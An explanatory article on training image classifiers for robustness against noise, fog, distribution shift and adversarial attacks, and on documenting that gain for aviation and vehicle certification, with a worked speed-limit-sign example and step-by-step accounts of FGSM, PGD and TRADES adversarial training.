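# Training for robustness and documenting the gain for certification

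## Learned components, robustness and the two meanings of certification

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing as rules. It is usually a neural network, a long formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set during training and then freeze. Engineers have built such components to spot drones in camera images, read runway signs and estimate the weight of a helicopter. Many of them do well on inputs that resemble their training data but badly on inputs that differ a little because of sensor noise, weather or deliberate interference.

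Robustness means keeping the required performance under such disturbances, and developers can improve it with several training techniques. If the component goes into an aircraft or another regulated product, they must also convince an assessor that the improvement is real. The assessor may be an aviation authority, an auditor or a notified body (an organisation that an EU government designates to check products).

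### How training works, and what a test score covers

Take a network that sorts photographs into categories. The developer collects photographs, attaches the right label to each, and splits the collection into a training set, a validation set and a test set. Write f(x) for the network's output on photograph x, and y for the right label. A loss function ℓ turns the gap between the two into a number, small for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training is a search for weights that make the average loss over the n training photographs small:

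(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The usual search method is gradient descent. For a small batch of photographs, a computer calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. The developer uses the validation set to compare settings, such as the step size, and doesn't use the test set until the end. Training also involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the photographs. A single number, the seed, determines all of these choices, so the same recipe with a different seed produces a different network.

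Clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed test inputs that the network handles correctly. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Austrian inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA, explains that clean accuracy is a fair estimate of future accuracy only if the training, test and future inputs are independent draws from the same source. Developers can easily break this condition by accident. One team split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and the validation data, and the network could memorise patients instead of learning to recognise pneumonia. Its score fell once the team kept each patient's X-rays in only one of the two sets.

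Even with a perfect split, the average loss does not measure errors on disturbed photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes ordinary training, which aims for correct answers at the observed points, from robust training, which aims for correct answers on a whole neighbourhood around each point. Two networks can give the same answers at the observed points but very different answers between them.

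D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this at Google in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on clean images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. Average accuracy fell to 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs and 10.0% under heavy motion blur. The standard deviation on pixelated images was 2.4 points, some twenty times the clean figure. A copy's clean score did not reliably predict its score on the corrupted images, so clean accuracy didn't show how large the drop would be or which copy would drop least.

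Bigger models trained on more data do better. In the same experiments, a larger network called BiT scored 86.2% on clean images and 55.5% on pixelated ones. But the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy remains, at least for small networks. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports a baseline for the small ResNet-18 of 69.2% on ImageNet and 32.9% on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of synthetically corrupted ImageNet images. The best current models score far higher, but small networks are often what fits on an aircraft's limited computers.

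### Perturbation sets and how to measure a change

A robustness requirement has to state the perturbation set, which is the set of changes the component must withstand. For images, researchers usually define this set as every change up to a certain size, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). They must also choose how to measure size.

Picture an image of three pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white: x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80). Something alters it to x′ = (0.53, 0.20, 0.76). The change is δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04). The three common measures give three different sizes for it:

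| Measure | Symbol | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single change | L∞ | max(0.03, 0, 0.04) | 0.04 |
| Euclidean distance | L2 | √(0.03² + 0² + 0.04²) | 0.05 |
| Sum of changes | L1 | 0.03 + 0 + 0.04 | 0.07 |

With a budget of 0.045, the altered image is inside the perturbation set under L∞ but outside it under L2 and L1, so ε specifies a perturbation set only when the norm is also stated.

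The differences grow with the size of the input. A common choice in image research is an L∞ budget of 8/255, which allows every pixel value to change by up to eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Schweighofer and colleagues link this choice to the sensitivity of human perception. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 12. A Euclidean budget of 1 excludes that change but allows a single value to go from 0 to 255, which the L∞ budget does not.

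An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within the perturbation set, so that the component errs. Formally, it is a point x′ = x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change under the chosen measure. Zhao cautions that such a set describes what an adversary may do and is not a complete theory of what people see as similar. Nobody will misread a detailed photograph rotated by a few degrees, but the rotation changes a great many pixel values by much more than 8/255.

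### Noise, weather, shift and attack

Inputs go wrong in several ways, and evidence about one is often useless for another.

A component can pass every noise test and still fail under a deliberate attack of the same size. Noise from sensors and electronics has no chosen direction, whereas an attacker searches the perturbation set for the change that does the most damage. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a component's score is a weighted sum of d pixel values, with weights of equal size w, some positive and some negative. If each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically changes by about εw√d. If an attacker matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight, the effects add up and the score changes by εwd. This is larger by a factor of √d, or about 388 for the photograph above. Real networks are not weighted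 sums, but Zhao uses the same kind of linear approximation to explain how changes too small to matter in any one pixel can change a network's answer.

Natural disturbances such as fog, rain and motion blur are not adversarial, but they follow a pattern and can change most of the image. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports tests in simulated fog of a drone detector trained with three different seeds. The tests used mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the detector finds each drone and draws a tight box around it. The score was 0.567 in clear air, 0.373 in the thinnest fog tested and 0.066 in fog twice as dense, and it varied little between seeds. It is unclear how far these results carry over to real fog. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors list imitating operating conditions with image filters, instead of collecting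 photographs in those conditions, among the typical mistakes they find developers making.

Distribution shift is a change in the whole population of inputs. For example, when a hospital buys a new camera, every later image looks slightly different. No image has an undisturbed original to compare it with, so there is no δ to measure and no ε to set. D'Amour and colleagues saw the effect of such a shift in ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease and differed only in the seed of their final training stage. The networks' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

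In a regulated product, a component's robustness requirements depend on its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which its developer specifies that it will work. If the ODD includes fog, the component has to perform in fog, and robustness training helps with that. If it doesn't, the surrounding system has to detect the fog and fall back on something else, and robustness training is no substitute for that detection.

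### Two meanings of certification

In product law, certification is an official approval in which an authority examines the evidence and declares that a product meets the rules. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) notes that the EU's basic aviation regulation makes certification the primary method of verifying compliance. Private bodies also issue certificates. Schweighofer and colleagues explain that their certificate confirms conformity with TÜV AUSTRIA's own audit catalogue and is not the assessment that the EU AI Act requires.

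Machine-learning papers use the word for something else entirely. "Certified robustness" there means a mathematical guarantee about one input x to one network:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

In machine learning, certification means a guarantee that no change in the perturbation set alters the network's output. *Robust Privacy* (2026) sorts the methods into two families. Deterministic methods calculate outer bounds on everything the network could output under those changes. Randomized smoothing has the network classify many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds except with a small failure probability that the user picks. Either guarantee is stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack, since the attacker may have searched badly. "Proved robustness" is a clearer name for the guarantee, because "certification" can then refer only to official approval.

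The guarantee also covers less than the word "certified" implies. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that its formula does not include the correct label. A classifier that gives every input the same class satisfies the formula everywhere, for any budget, but is useless. A guarantee can also be issued for an input that an attacker has already altered. They suggest that such guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security". That seems fair for components in service, where nobody knows the true label. The criticism is weaker for a test before approval, because the evaluator has the labels and can count only the inputs for which the network is both correct and provably stable.

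A proof also applies only to the weights it was computed for. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and then tried to prove robustness for 100 test images on each. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At an L∞ budget of 0.007, the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. This spread is close to a worst case, because the share of proofs is falling steeply at that budget (it averaged 81.6% at 0.006 and 22.3% at 0.008) and the networks had only ordinary training. Networks trained for robustness may vary less. Still, an assessor can infer very little from one network's proof about another network trained the same way with a different seed.

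### Why assessors look at training

Conventional software assurance relies on tracing. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers link every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and every line back to a requirement. A line that traces to no requirement is suspect because it might do something nobody asked for. Engineers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests have run.

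Neither check works for learned weights. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a survey by Airbus and the University of Toulouse (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of a runway detector. Nobody can describe how a runway looks in every light and all weathers, so developers supply a huge number of images and hope that these complete the specification. Training produces a mass of weights, and a reviewer cannot trace a given weight to a requirement. Every input also exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer.

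A frozen neural network gives the same output for the same input, apart from rounding differences between computers. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that DO-178C assumes this consistency and that neural networks break the assumption. The second claim is mostly wrong for frozen networks. The paper's stronger point, for which it cites earlier aviation research, is that the link between requirements and implementation is statistical. Engineers have to estimate by testing whether a detector finds 99% of runways, because they cannot determine this from its weights.

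Engineers can still trace the code back to the trained model. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) follows a "W-shaped" process from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. In the first half of the W, engineers set requirements for the learned part's performance, robustness and stability (small changes in the inputs should cause only small changes in the output, and small changes in the training data should cause only small changes in the trained model), and they train the model. In the second half, they treat the finished model as a specification and turn it into code under ordinary DO-178C rules. They can't trace the trained model back to the requirements in the same way, so evidence about the data and the training has to fill that gap. EASA calls the systematic work of producing this evidence learning assurance.

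Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration worries that ED-324, a draft joint standard, emphasises the development process at the expense of the deployed product. The results on seeds lend this worry some support, since a flawless process can produce a fragile network. But no test campaign can cover every possible input, so an assessor has reason to want evidence about both the process and the product. EUROCAE, the European body writing the standard with its US counterpart SAE, still lists ED-324 as a draft on its *WG-114* page, with a target date of 31 December 2026. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites demonstrations that the older rules are already workable for selected applications, including runway sign classification, up to level C. This is the middle of five levels, of which A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

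A developer who wants credit for robustness training first fixes the perturbation set, the budget and the required performance. The developer then trains the network, freezes it, measures it, and compares it with a baseline trained the same way but without the robustness technique. The developer writes the record last but has to collect most of its contents along the way.

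## Setting the robustness target before training

A testable robustness requirement specifies the disturbances, their maximum size, the metric, the pass level, and the part of the operational design domain (ODD) where that level must hold. "The classifier shall be robust to fog" specifies only the disturbance, so no test can show whether a network meets it. The disturbances and their sizes come from the ODD. The metric and the pass level come mostly from the hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what happens to people when the component makes an error.

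DIN SPEC 92001-2, a free specification from the German standards institute DIN (2020), sets out an order for this work. Developers first set the scope, context and criteria, then analyse the threat model, meaning what could disturb the inputs and how. They estimate the likelihood and impact of each threat, evaluate the component's robustness, and finally choose mitigations. They go through these steps once for deliberate attacks and once for natural disturbances. According to DIN's summary, *Robust AI*, the specification contains 53 technical requirements sorted by priority and suggests that developers sort their components into risk categories so that they put more effort into the riskier ones. Robustness training belongs to the last step because it remedies weaknesses found in the evaluation. Developers who start with adversarial training because it is the best-known method skip the steps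 that would show them what to train against.

### From hazards and operating conditions to a requirement

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a hazard analysis for a runway detector. Engineers traced dangerous outcomes back to the component failures that could cause them, and arrived at assurance level C and a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach, or one failed approach in 10,000. A camera takes many images during an approach, so engineers still have to decide how many bad images make a failed approach before they can test against that probability.

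The robustness target also depends on how the aircraft uses the output. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a system that reads airport signs and is intended to meet level C, but the same function could need level B or A if its output contributed to autonomous control of the aircraft.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) derives disturbances from a list of thirty factors that degrade car cameras, covering manufacturing variation, ageing, use, the environment and interference from the rest of the vehicle. Experts give each factor a few states, such as no lens scratch, a tolerable scratch and a scratch that impairs detection, and rule out impossible combinations. This leaves 252 combinations if each of the five groups is treated separately, but about 80 million if every group can combine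 with every other. The paper leaves the choice of the most critical combinations to future work. It also gives no magnitudes, so a developer has to assign numbers to states such as "low" and "high".

Each combination then becomes the condition in a requirement. In one example, a detector must locate pedestrians correctly when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, under a listed set of camera conditions. The earlier *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) separates performance and robustness requirements. One sets an accuracy of at least 0.93, and another calls for performance "as required" across a range of lighting. Shahbeigi and colleagues argue for putting both in one sentence, which seems better because a tester can then see which number applies under which conditions.

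Weather needs a further translation into image properties, because a network receives only pixel values. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work through the example of a runway detector in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* The geometry is easy to specify as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aircraft's aiming point and an angle of at most 4 degrees to either side. But engineers have to convert conditions such as mist into ranges of image brightness and contrast, and justify the conversion. They can also narrow the domain, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) does by limiting the same task to clear daylight without fog or rain. This removes fog from the perturbation set.

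### A worked example: speed-limit signs

A van limited to 130 km/h might use a camera and a network that reads speed-limit signs to warn a speeding driver. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the test for such systems. The system must determine the correct limit over at least 90% of the total distance driven and at least 80% of the distance on each of three road types. The regulation assumes an unobstructed view of the sign for at least one second, and excludes significantly damaged signs and weather that affects their visibility, such as fog, heavy rain or snow.

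Suppose the manufacturer also wants the system to work in thin fog. The camera, fog and sticker figures below are assumptions for illustration. A real developer would take them from data sheets, weather records and a security analysis.

At full speed the van covers 36 metres in a second, so we assume the camera reads signs between 65 and 25 metres ahead. If each pixel covers 0.0005 radians, a sign 0.8 metres wide spans about 25 pixels at 65 metres and 64 pixels at 25 metres.

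The sensor specification gives the noise level. Light arrives at random, so the count in a pixel that collects N electrons on average varies by about √N. Say that at the night setting 1,000 electrons make full white, the electronics add a variation of 5 electrons, and a hot sensor adds 200 stray electrons. Independent sources of noise add up by their squares:

√(1,000 + 5² + 200) = 35 electrons

That is a standard deviation of 0.035 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

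In fog, visibility V is roughly the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast, so the fraction left at distance d is 0.05^(d/V). If the ODD allows visibility down to 200 metres, a sign in the thickest allowed fog keeps 38% of its contrast at 65 metres and 69% at 25 metres.

Motion blur increases with the van's speed and the camera's exposure time. A sign s metres to the side drifts across the image at about v·s/d² radians per second, where v is the van's speed and d is the distance to the sign. If s is 5 metres and the exposure is 10 milliseconds, the sign smears over 6 pixels at 25 metres and less than 1 pixel at 65 metres. Blur is therefore mildest at long range, where fog is worst, and a developer who sets both according to distance avoids testing combinations that the van will never encounter.

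The attack budget depends on what an attacker can reach. Someone who controls the camera's data stream could alter every pixel slightly, but could just as easily send a false limit to the display, so the manufacturer leaves that threat to ordinary cybersecurity. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) allows such an omission only with a written argument approved by a team with expertise in safety, AI and the application. Anyone, however, can put a sticker on a sign. If a sticker covering 5% of the sign's face could go unnoticed for weeks, the budget should allow for a patch of about 160 pixels on the 64-pixel-wide sign. An L∞ or L2 budget describes this badly because the pixels in the patch may change completely while the rest stay the same.

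The regulation's 90% applies to the whole system, and the classifier is only one part. Suppose another part finds 98% of the signs, and a third correctly decides whether a sign applies to this vehicle and lane for 97% of those found. If every sign governed an equal stretch of road and the errors were independent, the classifier would have to read 0.90 / (0.98 × 0.97) = 94.7% of signs correctly, or 95% after rounding up. The same calculation for the 80% minimum gives 85%. The regulation sets no level for fog or stickers, so the manufacturer has to choose one. In this example, the manufacturer accepts 85% for both.

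Based on the hazard analysis, the manufacturer adds a second metric, with its own limit, for signs read too high. Reading 30 as 80 suppresses a warning the driver needs, while reading 80 as 30 only causes a needless one. Ordinary accuracy weights the two errors equally. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with skin-cancer detection, where a missed melanoma is much worse than a false alarm. If the network controlled the van's speed instead of warning the driver, signs read too low would also need a limit, because the van could lose power on a motorway.

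The written requirement applies to signs absent from the training data, at 25 to 65 metres and at speeds up to 130 km/h. Each sign counts once, however many images the camera takes of it, because failures on images of the same sign tend to occur together.

| Condition | Disturbances | Signs read correctly | Signs read as a higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, day or night | Noise up to 0.035; blur up to 6 pixels at 25 m, falling to 1 pixel at 65 m | At least 95% overall and 85% on each road type | At most 1% |
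| Fog with visibility of 200 m or more | The same noise and blur; contrast down to 69% at 25 m and 38% at 65 m | At least 85% | At most 1% |
| One sticker, clear air | Any patch up to 5% of the sign's face that leaves the number readable to people | At least 85%, with the patch chosen by an attacker | At most 5% |

The table treats fog and stickers separately and does not cover both at once, which is a common gap. For example, *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) reports checks of a prototype Airbus classifier against three common image disturbances, but leaves simultaneous changes of brightness and contrast to future work.

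### Two ways to get the budget wrong

An L∞ budget of 8/255, copied from image research, would exclude the disturbances that the table lists for the speed-limit sign. The budget equals 0.031, and noise at the level in the table changes more than a third of the pixel values by more than that. If the fog has a brightness of 0.8, a nearly black pixel in a digit can go from 0.10 to 0.53 at 65 metres, a change about fourteen times the budget. A sticker can turn a black pixel white. Even a very good score at 8/255 would therefore not show whether the network meets the requirement.

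The same budget can also be too large. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best network at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to label those images. An image counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.

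By that rule, 727 images no longer fitted their original labels. Some showed nothing recognisable. In 39% of the 727, the network and most of the human raters made the same wrong choice, because the attack had in effect changed the image to show a different object. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The study is small, with three raters from the same team, but it shows a real problem, which is that at this budget the benchmark counts answers as errors when a person would also give them. Preliminary results in the paper suggest that attacks used during training can create invalid images too.

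On a road sign, closing the two gaps on the left of a 3 turns it into an 8. On the 64-pixel sign, with digits drawn four pixels thick, this takes about 80 pixels, or 2.5% of the sign's face. A 5% budget with no other condition would include altered 30 signs that every driver would read as 80, and would require the network to classify them as 30. The last row of the table therefore allows only patches that leave the number readable.

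Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, show how to find that limit by experiment. They showed about 2,000 people car images altered in eight ways, including frost, blur and noise, and estimated how much change people tolerate. Their measure of visual change runs from 0, for no visible loss of quality, towards 1. For frost, they require that a network's accuracy not fall at all while the change is at or below 0.84. These limits give an upper bound on the perturbation set, and the ODD may call for less. If the ODD includes conditions that people can't cope with, the developer should probably narrow it.

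### Why the target has to come before the results

Small changes in a budget can turn a failure into a pass. In Le and Cao's experiment, cutting the budget from 0.008 to 0.006 raised the average share of images with a proof from 22% to 82%. A developer who sees those results first can choose 0.006 and report a success, and readers could not tell from the reported number that the budget was chosen afterward. The developer could choose the metric, the type of fog and the test roads in the same way. EASA's objective LM-02 therefore has applicants capture robustness metrics among the requirements for training.

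The speed-assistance regulation applies the same principle to road tests. The manufacturer, the approval authority and the technical service that runs the test must agree on a route outline beforehand. They must choose one where the result depends on the system's technical performance and not on an extreme route.

A target can still change after it is set. Cappi and colleagues describe their process as highly iterative, and developers may have to revise the ODD when they cannot build a dataset that covers it. They need to record each change with its reason, then test on data they have not already used to judge the network. If a manufacturer removes fog from the ODD because the network failed in fog, it has changed the product and must tell drivers that fog is not covered.

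### What counts as "appropriate"

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness but doesn't specify a number. The Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to vehicles and aircraft, which have their own approval laws, but the van is still a useful test of proposals for setting one.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that no general definition of robustness is enough. A developer has to say which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which disturbances, and both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They compare two studies of networks that look for disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney-cancer classifier with six kinds of attack. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from China and tested it on X-rays from the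 United States. Neither test would have covered the other classifier's main risk.

They conclude that standards written for all AI systems will leave too much to interpretation. They would keep general standards for principles and vocabulary, add domain-specific standards that list the relevant disturbances, and link both to a repository of tests and benchmarks that providers can help update.

The van example supports much of this argument. The speed-assistance regulation is close to a domain-specific standard and, unlike the AI Act, it specifies a metric, a level and the test conditions. But the Commission set that level for good weather and undamaged signs, and robustness matters most in the conditions it left out. A fuller standard could add fog and stickers on signs and specify how to test for them, but somebody would still have to decide how many misread signs are acceptable.

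Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call that kind of decision partly a value judgement. They expect European standards to prescribe procedures and leave the thresholds to providers and, eventually, to enforcement agencies. A developer who based the target on human performance would still have to choose between the average driver and the best one.

Tamponi and colleagues also have evaluators set the tolerated performance loss relative to a system that is already trained and tested. Taken literally, this conflicts with setting the target before training. A developer can avoid the conflict by fixing both the permitted drop and an absolute minimum in advance. Without the minimum, a network that reads 70% of signs in clear air and 65% in fog would seem robust because its performance drops by only five percentage points.

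Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, turn this idea into a formula. They wrote it for generative AI, such as chatbots, but nothing in it is specific to them:

required pass rate = max(floor, baseline − tolerated degradation)

The baseline here is the robustness that the provider claims in its technical documentation, not the performance of a comparison model. The floor is a minimum for the domain, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The provider records all three numbers with their sources so that an assessor can contest them. An automated check then compares the measured pass rate with the required rate, and the required rate with the floor. The second comparison cannot fail if the provider used the formula, so it only catches a required rate below the floor that someone entered by hand.

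Suppose the van's manufacturer claims that the classifier reads 92% of signs correctly in fog. The manufacturer tolerates a loss of 4 points and uses the 85% from its own requirement as the floor, so the required pass rate is max(85, 92 − 4) = 88%. A competitor with the same floor and tolerance that claims only 88% has to reach max(85, 84) = 85%. The formula sets a lower pass rate for a lower claim, and only the floor limits how far that rate can fall. Without a floor, a provider could claim 70%, tolerate a loss of 10 points and pass at 60%.

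In clear air the manufacturer can derive a floor from the regulation, as in the calculation that gave 95%. For fog and stickers it has only its own judgement, even with the formula. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their thresholds currently rest on expert judgement, and their two case studies give no values for the three terms. The formula also has no term for harm, so it would give the same threshold whether the network warned the driver or controlled the van's speed, unless the manufacturer changed the floor or the tolerance.

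The baseline term is more useful after approval, when it can stop an updated network from being much worse than the one the manufacturer described. For the first network, the manufacturer should use the hazard analysis and the ODD to set the floor before training, and treat that floor as the requirement.

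## Adversarial training, step by step

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against a network throughout its training and trains it to classify them correctly. It suits requirements where an attacker chooses the disturbance, such as the sticker on the speed-limit sign.

### The objective

Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the worst version of each training input that the perturbation set allows, instead of on the inputs as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this as a minimum over a maximum. For n training inputs it reads:

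min over θ of (1/n) Σ [ max over δ in S of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

Here θ denotes the weights of the network f, and S is the perturbation set. The attacker looks for the change δ in S that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the developer looks for the weights that minimize that loss (the outer minimum).

If the true inner maximum is small enough for an input, no allowed change can make the network err on it. But nobody can calculate that maximum exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it by running an attack. An adversarially trained network therefore comes with evidence that particular attacks failed, but no proof that it is robust.

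### The one-step attack, worked by hand

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, then moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

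For a classifier that adds up weighted inputs, this is exactly the worst change under an L∞ budget. Take one with two inputs, weights (2, −1) and bias −0.5, which answers "positive" when the score is above zero. The input (0.6, 0.4) belongs to the positive class, and its score is

2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3

Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.15. The attacker lowers the first coordinate to 0.45 because its weight is positive, and raises the second to 0.55 because its weight is negative. The score becomes 0.90 − 0.55 − 0.5 = −0.15, so the answer flips.

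The drop of 0.45 is the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.15 × (2 + 1). Dividing the original score by the same sum gives 0.3 / 3 = 0.1, the smallest budget that brings this input to the boundary between the classes. Multiplying all the weights and the bias by ten would make the classifier more confident, but the smallest budget would still be 0.1.

Now train on this point. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), and a step size of 0.1, each update adds a small multiple of the training input to the weights and the same multiple of 1 to the bias. Ordinary training uses the input (0.6, 0.4), while adversarial training uses (0.45, 0.55). After two updates the results are:

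| | Before | Two ordinary steps | Two adversarial steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (2, −1) | (2.050, −0.967) | (2.047, −0.942) |
| Bias | −0.5 | −0.416 | −0.395 |
| Score on the original input | 0.300 | 0.427 | 0.457 |
| Sum of the weights' sizes | 3.000 | 3.017 | 2.989 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.100 | 0.142 | 0.153 |
| Score after the worst change | −0.150 | −0.026 | 0.009 |

Both kinds of training raise the score, and a third ordinary step would also make this one point safe. But much of that gain comes from the bias, which cannot keep rising when the training set contains both classes, because a higher bias pushes negative examples towards the wrong answer. The more lasting difference is in the sum of the weights' sizes, which determines how far an attack with a given budget can shift the score. Ordinary training increased that sum here, while adversarial training reduced it.

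Images have far more than two inputs, so the sum can be large. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s that misclassified 1.6% of clean images. With a budget of 0.25 per pixel, the one-step attack raised the error to 99%.

They then trained a neural network on equal parts clean and attacked digits. Its error on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%, because random changes mostly cancel out. But the test used the same one-step attack as the training, which turned out to be a major limitation because it didn't measure the network's error under other attacks.

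### Several smaller steps

A deep network's loss is curved, so the direction that raises it fastest at the original image may be wrong a short distance away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and calculates a new direction at each one. Mądry and colleagues made it the standard attack for training. For an L∞ budget, the full procedure is:

1. Take a small batch of m training images and their labels.
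2. For each image, choose a random starting change δ, with every entry between −ε and ε.
3. Keep the weights fixed and calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered image x + δ.
4. Move every entry of δ by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Cut any entry of δ that has left the range from −ε to ε back to the nearest end of it, and keep the pixel values between black and white.
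6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times, often seven or ten.
7. Keep the changes fixed and update the weights: θ ← θ − η · (1/m) Σ ∇θ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), where η is the learning rate, the step size for the weights.
8. Go to the next batch and generate new adversarial examples, because the old ones targeted the old weights.

Step 7 needs justification because changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem. For smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. Even so, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

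They also checked whether PGD tends to miss much worse changes to an image. For five images from each of two datasets, they started the attack from 100,000 random points. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that more restarts would add little. It is weaker evidence about attacks that don't follow gradients, and a few isolated, much worse points could still exist.

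### TRADES: weighing clean against robust error

Developers may not want to train only on attacked images, because clean accuracy usually suffers. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the problem in two:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a class boundary for an allowed change to cause a misclassification. Their main CIFAR-10 network had a clean error of 15.1% and a robust error of 43.4%, so its boundary error was the difference, 28.3%.

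Their method, TRADES, has a term in the loss for each part:

(1/n) Σ [ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + β · max over δ in S of D(f(xᵢ), f(xᵢ + δ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, D measures how far the network's output on the altered image moves from its output on the clean one. The weight β (1/λ in the paper) sets the balance between the two terms. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images. The algorithm needs a small change because D is at its minimum at the clean image, where its gradient is zero. The attack therefore has to start from a slightly disturbed copy.

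Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked each network with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β increases, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 1 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2. A developer with a required clean accuracy can start from the largest β that meets it on the validation set.

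### The choices and what they cost

The training budget should at least match the required one. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a budget of 0.3 and found that its accuracy held up to 0.3 but dropped sharply just beyond it.

The choice of perturbation set matters as much as the size of the budget. An L∞ budget would be wrong for training the van's sign reader, which has to withstand a sticker. The developer can keep the algorithm and change the attack so that it picks a patch position, lets PGD alter only the pixels inside the patch, and allows those pixels the full range from black to white. Someone still has to check that the resulting stickers leave the number on the sign readable.

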